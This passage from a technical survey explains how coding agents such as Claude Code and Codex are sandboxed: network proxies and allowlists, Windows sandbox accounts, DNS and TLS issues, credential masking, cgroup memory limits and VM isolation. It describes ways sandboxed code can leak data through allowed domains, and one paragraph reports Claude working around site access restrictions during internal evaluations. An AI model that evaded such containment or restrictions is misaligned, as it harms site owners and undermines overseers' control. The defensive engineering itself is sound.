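This makes the design safe against uncooperative programs but inconvenient for some harmless ones. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers among the tools that ignore the variables, and these cannot connect even to an allowed host. Only TCP traffic can leave, so `ping` fails too. On Linux, `localhost` inside the sandbox is private to the command, so a test cannot directly reach a database that the developer started outside. A macOS setting allows such connections, but it opens every service listening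 on the machine, and the command could then use a service that requires no password to act outside the sandbox. The usual workaround on either system is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which also removes its file limits.

The proxy's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command requests a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews the domains together with the command, and any it approves are open to that command only. In the mode that skips permission prompts, all traffic must still pass through the proxy, but by default the proxy refuses only the domains on its denied list. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse every unlisted domain in every mode, without asking.

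These rules do not cover Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules, or tools from Model Context Protocol servers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, describes a similar exception. The developer's network rules apply to Model Context Protocol servers that connect from the developer's own environment, but not to remote ones, which connect from OpenAI's service.

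### How Codex came to enforce its network limit on Windows

Linux and macOS can cut off the network for one command and its descendants. Windows has no ready-made equivalent. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version of Codex had no sandbox. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything unrestricted.

He first considered three tools built into Windows. AppContainer isolates programs strongly, but it is for applications that can state in advance exactly what they need, and Codex runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else the agent chooses. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, provides even stronger isolation, but Codex has to work with the user's real files and tools, and the Home editions of Windows do not include Windows Sandbox.

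The third tool, Mandatory Integrity Control, labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher label than its own. Codex could have labelled both its commands and the project folder low, but then every other process labelled low could have written to the project.

Wiesen's team therefore built its own sandbox, and at first wanted it to work without administrator rights. To limit file writes, the team found a mechanism that Windows itself enforces, the write-restricted token. Windows gives each user, group and login session a security identifier, or SID, and each file has a list of which SIDs may do what to it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. Every process carries a token that records its identity. If that token is write-restricted, Windows allows a write only when both the user and at least one SID from a second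 list inside the token have permission to write to the file.

Codex created a SID called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user had configured. It explicitly denied the SID write access to project folders that it keeps read-only, such as `.git`. It then ran the agent's commands with a write-restricted token whose second list contained `sandbox-write` and the SIDs for the login session and the group Everyone. If a test tried to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder, the first check would succeed because the developer can write there. The second would normally fail because none of the listed SIDs has write access there.

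The team found no comparable way to limit network access without administrator rights, so the first design relied on the environment it gave to each command. Besides setting the proxy variables to a dead address, it made Git fail at once when it tried to connect over SSH. It also put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones in the list of folders that Windows searches for programs. None of this stopped a program that opened its own connection. The sandbox therefore enforced its limit on writes, but its limit on network access was only advisory. Wiesen considered this weakness serious enough to justify a redesign.

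With administrator rights the team could use the firewall, but the firewall could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's other programs. The commands ran as the developer, so a rule for that user would also have blocked the developer's browser. Only the commands carried the `sandbox-write` SID, but it was on the token's second list, and Windows Firewall can match only the token's main identity, which was still the developer's. Rules for particular programs covered too little or too much, and a rule for a port such as 443, which encrypted web traffic uses, would have applied to everything on the machine. The commands therefore needed their own main identity, which meant a separate user account.

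The redesigned sandbox needs administrator rights once, during setup. The setup program creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the first. It encrypts the passwords for both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, which limits writing as before, but the token now belongs to one of the new users.

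Starting a command became more complicated because the harness runs as the developer, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process with another user's restricted token. The harness therefore starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, as the sandbox user. That program creates a restricted token for its own account and uses it to start the command.

The new accounts also could not read some files that Codex was supposed to read, since Windows users cannot normally read one another's home folders. The setup program therefore grants the accounts permission to read the developer's home folder and several system folders. A separate account could have kept the developer's private keys out of reach, but the sandbox is meant to let Codex read whatever the developer can read, so the separate account is useful mainly for the firewall.

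The design has other drawbacks. The file rules are permissions stored on the disk, so changing them can be slow, whereas on macOS Codex only has to generate a new Seatbelt profile. The firewall rules also do not distinguish between destinations. They block all internet access for commands running as the offline user and do not restrict the online user, so they cannot allow `npm install` to reach only the package registry.

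### Rules by port, address, name and request

A network rule can use several kinds of information, and each leaves some connections indistinguishable from one another.

| The rule matches | Example | It cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Port | TCP port 443 | Any two encrypted websites |
| Address | One server's address, port 443 | Services that share the server |
| Domain name | `registry.npmjs.org` | Downloads and uploads at the same site |
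| Web request | Only `GET` requests to a certain path | Requests of the same form with different contents |

Port rules are the easiest to enforce, because Landlock can apply them in the kernel without a proxy. They can stop a test from sending email or logging in to other machines on the usual ports. But almost every website uses port 443, so a rule that lets `npm` reach the registry also lets it reach nearly the whole web.

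Address rules are narrower, but one address often serves many sites because web hosting and content delivery companies put many customers behind the same servers. Wang and Zheng therefore consider port and address rules necessary but not sufficient, since an address that an agent legitimately uses may also lead to a service an attacker controls.

Domain names are closer to how developers think, and Claude Code uses them in both its settings and its prompts. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` saves work but allows every current and future subdomain, including any that the domain's owner lets customers create.

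Request rules are the most specific. They can filter by method (`GET` to fetch something, `POST` to send something), host and path, and Sandlock supports all three. For example, a rule could let `npm` fetch libraries from the registry but not publish them. A read-only rule makes it harder to send data out but does not prevent it, because the sender of a `GET` request still chooses some of its text, at least in the address.

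### Fixing the address behind a name

Programs connect to numerical addresses, so a program that has a domain name must first look up its address in the domain name system (DNS). Whoever owns the domain controls the answer and can change it at any time. If the sandbox looks up a name and approves the address, but the program looks up the name again when it connects, the second answer may be a different address that nobody checked. This is the same time-of-check to time-of-use race that affects seccomp filters. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the answer deliberately, usually to reach a machine inside a private network through an outside name.

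One remedy is to look up each hostname once and keep the resulting addresses. Sandlock does this for every allowed hostname when the sandbox starts, and the program can then connect only to those addresses. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that this rules out wildcards, because a wildcard doesn't specify which hostnames to look up. Fixed addresses also suit short commands better than long sessions, since a service may move to a new address while the sandbox is running.

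In Claude Code, the program gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks up the address only if the allowlist permits that name. The proxy refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. These include the machine's own addresses and 169.254.169.254, where programs on a cloud server can get information about the server, often including its credentials. Anthropic added this check in version 2.1.284, and earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. An allowed name can still resolve to a private address on a company's internal network, which many developers need to reach. The proxy skips the check if it forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy does the lookup.

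Doing DNS lookups outside the sandbox also helps keep programs from leaking data. A lookup sends a name to an outside server, and that name can carry data. Programs with no network route cannot send lookups themselves, and Claude Code's proxy looks up only names that it has already allowed.

### What a proxy sees with and without decryption

Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. When `npm` requests a connection to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, the proxy opens it, and `npm` and the registry then negotiate encryption keys that the proxy does not have. The proxy has access to the requested name, port, timing and amount of data, but not to the method, path, passwords or content, so it cannot apply request rules.

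The proxy also relies on the program inside the sandbox to name the site it is contacting, and cannot check that the encrypted request is really meant for that site. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist, and recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic where this matters.

To decrypt traffic, the proxy has to impersonate the website. A program normally accepts a site's certificate only if it was signed by a certificate authority the program trusts. Whoever sets up the sandbox therefore creates a new authority, configures the programs inside to trust it, and gives the proxy the authority's private key. When `npm` connects to the registry, the proxy signs a certificate for the registry and presents it. `npm` then encrypts its request and sends it to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, applies its rules, and forwards it to the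 real registry over a second encrypted connection.

Some programs have their own list of trusted authorities and will reject the certificate of a proxy that decrypts traffic until someone configures them separately. The proxy also handles every password and token in readable form, so a flaw in it does more damage. Sandlock decrypts traffic only if the user chooses it, and otherwise relies on rules about addresses and ports. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting that is meant to protect credentials and does not filter content.

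A company that wants to filter content has to supply its own proxy. Claude Code's allowlist, prompts and check for local addresses don't apply to traffic sent through that proxy, so the company's proxy has to provide those controls. Claude Code runs separate proxies for different kinds of traffic, and if the company replaces only one, a command may still be able to send data through the other under different rules.

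Decrypting traffic still does not show a proxy where the data came from. The proxy may fail to recognise a private spreadsheet once a program has compressed or encoded it, which is one reason for kernel rules that track data from file to network. A cap on outbound bandwidth does not help much either, since a password is only a few bytes long.

### What an allowed destination permits

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's service at `api.anthropic.com`, so its proxy has to allow traffic to that domain. An outside party showed Anthropic that a user's files could be sent to that domain from inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine and the allowlist had both worked as configured, but the proxy checked where traffic was going and not whose credentials it carried.

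Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because code in the sandbox can use every function at an allowed domain. For example, Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` to run the model, but that domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects anyone else's key. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily do this check on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to identify its token. However, the proxy is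 only as secure as the virtual machine's kernel.

The same reasoning applies to most large services. A developer may allow `github.com` so that an agent can download code, but anyone can open an account there and receive data, and Anthropic gives it as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. A company can test each entry on an allowlist by asking what a stranger with an account at that site could receive through it. If this is a concern, the company can restrict requests by method and path, check whose credentials they carry, or allow only an internal copy of the site that accepts no uploads.

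These limits help little when an agent has to search the open web, because no short list of domains would be enough. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. Anthropic did so because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including working around restrictions on access to data, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Cutting the connection is blunt, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model might do at each site. The cut does have to be enforced. In the incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

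### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Network rules limit where a stolen password can go. If the password never enters the sandbox, code inside cannot steal it at all.

One approach is to hide the credential. Claude Code can block reads of files and remove environment variables that a developer lists, but commands that need the credential then stop working. For example, GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, cannot log in without a token.

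A second approach is to give the sandbox a weaker credential. Claude Cowork keeps the user's real credentials in the host's keychain, where operating systems store passwords, and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for that session. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's login. OpenAI tells developers to keep their main application key outside the agent's environment and to supply a restricted key that can only connect environments to OpenAI's service. OpenAI assumes that code written by the agent can read the restricted key, so the protection comes from limiting what the key permits. It also warns that moving a secret from a secure store into the environment when a session starts still exposes it.

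With a third approach, a command can use a powerful credential without ever holding it. Claude Code calls this masking, and it works as follows for a GitHub token:

1. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder where the token would normally be.
2. `gh` puts the placeholder into a request to `api.github.com`, as if it were the token.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that this host may receive the real token.
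4. It replaces the placeholder with the token, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

If the command logs the placeholder or sends it somewhere else, it exposes only a useless string. If the proxy is not set to decrypt traffic, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the real credential does not leak.

The list of hosts in step 3 is optional, but omitting it weakens the protection, because the proxy then inserts the real token into requests to every domain on the configured allowlist. Claude Code ignores masking rules that come with a repository, because they would let the author of a downloaded project choose where the proxy sends a real credential.

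Some services make masking harder. A program that uses Amazon's cloud signs each request with its secret key and does not send the key itself. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. According to Anthropic, the proxy cannot do this for certain requests, such as streaming uploads, and it blocks them if they were signed with a placeholder.

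To mask a file on Linux, Claude Code has commands read a copy with a placeholder in it, while on macOS it normally blocks the whole file. The user can supply a pattern that picks out the secret and leaves the rest of the file readable. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default, so blocking the file is safer when the pattern might miss the secret.

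Masking prevents a command from copying a credential but not from using it. If the GitHub token can delete repositories, a hijacked command can send a deletion request with the placeholder, and the proxy will insert the real token. So the credential still needs narrow rights, or the proxy has to check what each request would do. Anthropic chose the second option for the cloud version of Claude Code. Git commands in the sandbox log in to a proxy with a limited credential made for the purpose. The proxy verifies the credential and checks details such as whether a push goes to the branch configured for the session before attaching the real GitHub token. A hijacked command can still push bad code, but only to that branch.

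## Limits on memory, processor time and processes

A test run that breaks no file or network rules can still make the developer's computer unusable. A bug may make it use up all the memory or start new processes endlessly. On a server shared by many agents, one agent's tests can slow down or kill another's work in the same way. The main protection on Linux is the control group, or cgroup, a set of processes whose total memory, processor time and process count the kernel tracks and limits.

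### The tree of groups

Cgroups appear as a tree of folders, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Creating a folder creates a group, and writing a number to one of its files sets a limit. A process starts in the same group as its parent, so `npm`, the test runner and everything the test runner starts count toward the same limits. A group's limits also cover the groups beneath it. If an agent's group may use 4 GB of memory, two subgroups with limits of 3 GB each can use no more than 4 GB between them.

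In version 1 of cgroups, each type of resource could have its own tree. Version 2 has a single tree for all of them, and Corbet (2025), in *Memory controller performance improvements*, describes a long-running effort to remove version 1 from the kernel. These are the version 2 files that matter most for agents:

| File | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Above this amount, takes memory back from the group and slows its processes |
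| `memory.max` | Never lets the group exceed this amount, and kills processes if it has to |
| `memory.low`, `memory.min` | Protects this much of the group's memory when other groups need more |
| `cpu.max` | Limits processor time in each short period |
| `pids.max` | Refuses to create more than this number of processes and threads |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Pauses every process in the group and below it |
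| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every process in the group and below it |

The limits `memory.high` and `memory.max`, both of which Butt (2026) calls throttling limits in *Reimagining Memory Cgroup (memcg_ext)*, work differently. When a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel reclaims memory from it, for example by dropping cached copies of files or moving rarely used data to disk. It also makes processes wait when they ask for more memory. It does not kill anything, so a group can stay above this limit for a while. When a group reaches `memory.max` and the kernel cannot reclaim enough, the out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in the group, usually the one using the most memory. An administrator can set `memory.oom.group` to have the kernel kill the whole group together, so that a test runner, for example, is not left waiting for a database that no longer exists.

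Running out of processor time has milder effects. `cpu.max` sets a quota and a period, and a quota of 200 milliseconds per 100-millisecond period allows as much work as two cores can do. Processes that use up the quota wait for the next period, so a test stuck in an endless loop runs slowly but doesn't stop until it reaches a time limit, which the harness usually provides. `pids.max` protects against a script that keeps starting copies of itself. Once the group reaches the limit, attempts to start another process fail with an error, which leaves process IDs for the rest of the machine.

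Freezing and killing apply to a whole subtree. Without `cgroup.kill`, a harness would have to list the processes and kill them one by one, and any of them might start a new one in the meantime. With `cgroup.kill`, the kernel handles these new processes. A frozen command keeps its data in memory and can continue later, although its network connections may time out. Freezing stops the command from using more memory but does not by itself free any for others.

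These limits lie below the application only if the agent cannot write to the files that set them. If a command could raise its own `memory.max`, or move itself to a group with no memory limit, the limit would be only advisory. The program that sets up the sandbox must therefore prevent the agent from writing to the control files of the agent's top group. It can safely let the agent create subgroups, since the top group's limits still apply to them.

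### Limits on single processes and limits by interception

Unix systems had resource limits long before cgroups, and a shell's `ulimit` command still sets them. Most of these limits apply to one process at a time. Each child process inherits the limit, but its usage is counted separately, so a test runner with a 2 GB limit that starts eight workers can use 18 GB in total. A limit on processor seconds has the same weakness, because the count starts from zero for every new process. The limit on the number of processes is instead too broad, because it counts everything the user is running, including the developer's browser and editor.

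The usual memory limit of this kind, `RLIMIT_AS`, also works poorly for many programs because it caps address space, the range of memory addresses a process has reserved. A process can reserve addresses without using any RAM for them, and JavaScript engines such as the one in Node.js routinely reserve large ranges. A limit low enough to protect the machine may therefore stop a harmless program from starting.

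Sandlock's supervisor does its own accounting by intercepting the system calls that request memory or start processes and keeping running totals. It ends a process that requests too much memory, and limits processor time by repeatedly pausing and resuming the command. The memory total again measures address space, and it misses growth that doesn't involve an intercepted call, such as that of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for trusted code with bugs, but consider cgroups stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. With cgroups, the kernel counts memory when it allocates it, whichever call led to the allocation.

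### How much memory coding agents use

Setting a cgroup's limits requires knowing how much memory and processor time an agent normally uses. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. The researchers recorded 144 runs, covering 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. Each run had its own container, with no resource limits, which held both the harness and its commands. The researchers sampled memory and processor use once a second on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of RAM.

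The harness used about 185 MB of memory throughout. Commands added bursts of one or two seconds that typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. The most extreme task, in a medical imaging library called pydicom, peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4 to 1. Zheng and colleagues put the peak-to-average ratio for ordinary cloud services at 2 or 3 to 1.

The size of a memory burst depended on what the command did. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, and commands for exploring files added 4.5 MB. Test runs added much more, and with Haiku the largest 5% of them added at least 518 MB. All these commands run through the same shell tool, so the tool's name is a poor guide to how much memory a call needs.

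Memory bursts mostly occurred during tool calls, but the proportion depended on the model. With Haiku, 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB came during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time. With GLM, 67.3% came during tool calls, which took up 35.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the higher figure, but about a third of GLM's bursts happened outside any recorded tool call, and limits on individual tool calls might miss them.

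In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and once it did so 56 times. Memory from earlier attempts sometimes remained in use, up to 502 MB, so a memory limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for later ones.

Processor use was low by comparison, averaging 13.2% of one core in Haiku runs and 7.6% in GLM runs, with brief peaks above a full core. Waiting for the model took 40 to 45% of each task's time, and starting the container and the harness took another 31 to 48%, mainly because the container software had to process very large disk images.

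### A limit at the peak or near the average

A company that wants to run as many of these agents as possible on the 128 GB machine has to decide how much memory to reserve for each. The table counts 128 GB as 128,000 MB and reserves none of it for the rest of the system.

| Memory reserved per agent | Where the figure comes from | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,060 MB | Peak of the pydicom task | 31 |
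| 2,000 MB | A more typical high peak | 64 |
| 264 MB | Average of the pydicom task | 484 |
| 185 MB | The harness alone | 691 |

Peak memory use ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks that all ran in the same kind of container. The pydicom task finishes with `memory.max` at 4,060 MB, but on average 93% of its reservation is unused. At 264 MB, the first large test run exceeds the limit and the kernel kills the run. Raising the limit to 2,000 MB does not solve the problem, because the pydicom task still fails and smaller tasks still leave most of their memory unused.

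Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not the processor, limits how many agents fit on a machine. That is true when the company reserves memory for peaks, because even 64 Haiku agents would keep only about 8 of the 24 cores busy. But if the memory problem were solved, the processor would become the bottleneck at about 180 agents, since each uses 13.2% of a core. The 484 agents in the table could therefore not run at full speed.

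Sharing the memory for bursts avoids much of the dilemma. A hundred agents need 18,500 MB for their harnesses, which leaves 109,500 MB, enough for 28 simultaneous bursts as large as pydicom's. Zheng and colleagues found that demand is near its peak less than 2% of the time, so if the bursts are independent, about two of the hundred agents will be in one at any moment. The company could run three times as many agents this way as it could by reserving peak memory for each. But bursts may still coincide, or one faulty test may take the whole shared pool, and the system then needs a way to decide which command waits.

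Zheng and colleagues list three drawbacks of killing an agent and starting again: the container has to start from scratch, the agent loses minutes of accumulated context, and the second attempt may take a different route. When they ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

However, the loss of context depends partly on design. Context is lost if the OOM killer ends the harness, which can happen when the harness and its commands share a group. The killer usually picks the largest process, so it would often end the test runner and leave the harness running, unless `memory.oom.group` is set. Putting the harness in a separate group from its commands removes most of the danger. Zheng and colleagues also state that nobody can save the context and restore it elsewhere, but Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all store transcripts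 on disk. If the transcript survives, a restarted harness can recover the conversation, but not the running processes or the data they held in RAM.

### Three mismatches with existing controls

Zheng and colleagues sort the shortcomings of existing tools into three mismatches. The first is granularity, since administrators normally set one limit for a whole container, while needs change from one command to the next. A soft limit does not solve this, because the kernel may reclaim memory from the harness when the test runner is using too much. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, also assigns processor time and memory together in a single service class, but processor and memory use often moved in opposite directions in the measured tasks.

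Tools that wait for a memory shortage before reacting can act too late. Programs such as `systemd-oomd` monitor a kernel measure of how long processes wait for memory, and kill a group when the wait becomes too long. Detecting the problem and responding takes tens of milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues argue that a burst is over by then, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that bursts last one or two seconds. The speed at which memory use grows is a better argument. At the highest rate they recorded, 3 GB a second, a command can take another 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, enough to reach a hard limit before the monitoring program reacts. Tools that resize containers over minutes are clearly too slow.

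The adaptability mismatch arises with tools that set limits from past use, as Google's Autopilot does for its data centres. These tools work when a job behaves much the same each time, but coding agents vary more. Neither the number of conversation rounds nor the amount of text the model produced was a useful predictor of peak memory. The evidence about repeated runs is weaker, because it comes from a single task and the published comparison covers running time, not memory. Past peaks for a given project might still be a fair guide to future ones.

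### Groups for single tool calls

AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues built in response, gives each tool call its own cgroup inside the agent's group. It replaces the shell with a small wrapper. When the harness runs `npm test`, the following happens:

1. The wrapper creates a temporary group for this command and moves the command into it.
2. Everything the command starts joins the same group and counts towards its limits.
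3. If memory runs short, a program in the kernel slows the command down, and later freezes it if necessary.
4. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and running time and deletes the group.

The harness needs no changes as long as it runs commands through the shell in the usual way. A command started another way doesn't get its own group, but the limits on the agent's whole group still apply to it.

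The third step uses small eBPF programs in the kernel. One uses a Linux feature called `sched_ext` to help choose which process runs next, and gives priority to commands that need quick responses. Another decides how long a process has to wait when its group exceeds a memory limit. Both run while the kernel is already handling the request, which avoids the delay of waking a separate monitoring program. They are meant to make a less important agent wait so that the kernel does not have to kill any processes.

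The agent can also set an environment variable before a command to declare whether it will need much memory or little, and the wrapper chooses a `memory.high` value accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or slows it beyond recovery, the wrapper adds a plain-language note to the error output, giving the peak memory and suggesting a smaller job. If the full test suite used too much memory, for example, the model can use the note to decide to run the tests one folder at a time. An ordinary batch job could not adapt in this way.

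The hints are advisory. An agent can underestimate its needs, and a hijacked agent can always claim to need a lot. This is acceptable because a hint only divides the agent's own budget, and the limit on the agent's whole group applies whatever the agent declares.

### What the tests of AgentCgroup found

The evaluation replayed three memory recordings from the earlier runs instead of using live agents. The replay ran at 50 times normal speed on a machine with four cores and 16 GB of RAM. One recording, with a peak of 421 MB, represented a high-priority agent. The other two, with peaks of 406 MB each, represented low-priority agents. Zheng and colleagues compared AgentCgroup with a setup that had no isolation between the three.

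In one test, the three processes had 1,100 MB of memory to share, but their peaks added up to 1,233 MB. Without isolation, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished because the kernel program delayed the low-priority processes 239 times. The high-priority process took 2.8% longer. The paper reports survival rates of 100% with AgentCgroup and 66% without it, a difference of one process out of three.

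A second test allowed 1,300 MB of memory. The slowest 5% of the high-priority agent's memory requests took at least 71 milliseconds without isolation and at least 50 with AgentCgroup, a reduction of 29%. The typical request took 0.3% longer with AgentCgroup, so the mechanism itself adds little delay.

These results show that delaying processes in the kernel can prevent a kill. They do not show that the new kernel hooks are necessary, because the experiment compared them with no isolation, not with carefully chosen values of `memory.high` and `memory.low`, which any current kernel supports. The replay also did not test the hints and feedback, because a recorded agent cannot respond to an error message by choosing a smaller job. The measurements come from one harness and one collection of tasks, and Zheng and colleagues list live agents and other frameworks as future work.

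### Whether the kernel includes the hooks

AgentCgroup's memory control also needs changes to Linux that were still under review when Zheng and colleagues published their paper. They cited the third version of a patch set that Zhu had posted in January 2026. Zhu (2026), in *mm*, posted a seventh version in May, still marked as a request for comments. The new version renames the hook that AgentCgroup uses and lets the hook delay a process even when its group's memory use is below `memory.high`.

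In Zhu's main example, a high-priority program holds 3 GB of memory while it sleeps, much like an agent waiting for its model. `memory.low` protects that memory, which slows a busy low-priority program. When an eBPF program withdrew the protection while the first program was idle, the second ran about 37 times faster. Other kernel developers questioned whether this requires eBPF. In an emailed reply, *Re*, Hocko (2026) asked why an administrator's program could not change the protection as needed. The objection has some merit, because an ordinary program could count events per second and switch protection on for a second at a time, as Zhu's example does. In a second *Re*, Arif (2026) suggested that a plain new setting could handle another of Zhu's uses, reclaiming memory in the background.

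Corbet (2026), in *Controlling memory management with BPF*, reported from a developers' meeting in May that many people had proposed eBPF interfaces for memory management but none had entered the main kernel. Roman Gushchin, who led the session, called safety the hardest problem to solve, since a faulty program could leave the system unable to reclaim memory. He also listed the overhead of running extra code in places where the kernel has to be very fast. He considered the most important obstacle to be that kernel developers might have to support the hooks indefinitely.

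Linux 7.1 does not include Zhu's hooks. The patches would add them to an existing file, but that file's history in the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/mm/bpf_memcontrol.c, branch v7.1* (2026) contains only functions that let eBPF programs find a group and read its memory statistics. Torvalds announced a test release of Linux 7.4 in November (*Linux 7.4-rc2*, 2026), so anyone who wants the hooks would need to check the kernel they plan to run.

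A harness can already implement much of AgentCgroup's design. It can create a group for each command, set `memory.high` and `memory.max`, freeze or kill the group, and tell the model how much memory a failed command used. On many Linux desktops, the service manager systemd can create such a group without administrator rights. The harness still lacks a custom rule inside the kernel for how long each process should wait.

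### Tokens, spending and work done elsewhere

An agent can stay within all these limits and still run up a large bill. The model's provider usually charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The harness waits while the provider's server works, so the local kernel records almost no processor time. Sharma and Shah warn that an agent can use unlimited model time while appearing idle to the operating system.

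Retries can quickly increase the number of tokens a model reads. Suppose an agent's conversation contains 20,000 tokens when it first runs a failing test, and each attempt adds 1,000. The harness sends the whole conversation again each time. After 56 attempts, the worst case Zheng and colleagues found, the model has read about 2.7 million tokens. Many providers charge less for repeated text. The kernel would record all of this only as a series of small network messages.

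Sharma and Shah put cost budgets and request-rate limits in the layer that passes on the agent's tool calls, which also allocates the model's time in bounded portions. A harness can enforce such limits on its own requests. But if a command it runs can read the key for the model's service, that command can make requests the harness never counts, either directly or by starting a second agent. The budget therefore has to be enforced where every request must pass. One such place is the provider's server, which counts the tokens and can refuse a key that has reached its limit. Another is a proxy outside the sandbox that holds the real key, like the proxies that keep other credentials away from the agent.

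When several agents share a token budget, a proxy that checks the balance before each request but subtracts the tokens afterward can let them exceed it. If 60,000 tokens remain and two agents each ask for 50,000, the proxy may approve both. A safer proxy reserves the most tokens a request could use, calculated from the input length and the maximum answer length, before forwarding it. The proxy then returns any unused tokens to the budget.

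For the same reason, the kernel cannot limit work on other machines. A command that rents a hundred cloud servers uses little memory and sends only a few requests, and the servers keep running after `cgroup.kill` has ended the command. The limit has to come from the cloud provider, as a quota on the account or a credential that cannot create expensive resources. Sharma and Shah add that a system ending an agent should also cancel its outstanding requests, revoke its tokens, and record what remains to be undone when a request cannot be cancelled.

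The count also leaves out some local work. If a test sends a heavy query to a database that the developer started separately, the kernel charges the memory to the database's group. Limiting that work requires either a limit on the database or a test that starts its own copy inside the sandbox. None of the files in the table above limits how much disk space a command fills. That requires a disk quota or a separate filesystem of fixed size. `memory.max` also doesn't cover memory on a graphics processor, and dividing that memory between users requires different mechanisms.

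## Giving the agent a separate kernel

Mount rules, Landlock, seccomp and cgroups all depend on one program, the host's kernel. If the test runner exploits a kernel flaw that lets it run its own code in kernel mode, it can turn off all these limits. Ordinary containers have the same weakness. A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, its own cgroup and a packaged set of files. From inside, it resembles a separate machine, but its processes make system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the host.

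*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that run untrusted code, such as code written by agents. It counted entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws, for the two years to May 2026. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, while the five programs that provide the isolation had 11 in total. The kernel's count overstates the danger, because its developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that could matter for security, and many of the flaws are in drivers that a test runner cannot reach. Still, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and a seccomp filter can only reduce the number within reach by blocking some system calls. Docker's standard filter still permits 361 calls unconditionally.

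The alternative is to have something other than the host's kernel answer the test runner's system calls. gVisor uses a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and a virtual machine uses a second Linux kernel. WebAssembly replaces system calls with only the functions that someone has chosen for the code.

### gVisor's kernel in user mode

When a test runner inside gVisor tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to its own kernel, the Sentry. The Sentry runs in user mode and has its own code for files, processes, memory and networking. According to Google Cloud's guide *GKE Sandbox*, gVisor re-implements most Linux system calls, and containers need no changes to run on it.

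The Sentry still makes system calls to the host's kernel for some things, such as getting more memory, but a seccomp filter limits it to 84 different calls, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count. To attack the host's kernel with calls of its own choosing, hostile code would first have to take over the Sentry, and even then it could use only those 84. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws.

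Interception adds time to each system call, so a command such as `npm install`, which writes thousands of small files, slows down more than one that mostly computes. Some programs also fail because the Sentry returns an error for `io_uring`, a fast interface for reading and writing that some databases use, and for `userfaultfd`, which lets a program handle its own page faults.

Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, where each session gets a temporary filesystem on Anthropic's servers. The main purpose there is to protect the servers and to protect customers from one another.

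### A second Linux kernel in a small virtual machine

Processors that support virtual machines have a guest mode, in which a second kernel can run and manage its own processes. The hypervisor keeps an extra set of memory tables that the guest cannot change, and these determine which parts of the host's memory the guest can reach. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud, runs on a Linux host and shares the hypervisor's work with KVM, a component of the host's kernel. Suppose a test runner in a Firecracker microVM reads a file:

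1. The test runner makes a system call, and the processor switches to the guest's kernel.
2. The guest's kernel checks its own permissions. If the data is already in the guest's memory, it returns the data and the host does nothing.
3. Otherwise the guest's kernel sends a request to a virtual disk. The processor leaves guest mode, and KVM notifies Firecracker.
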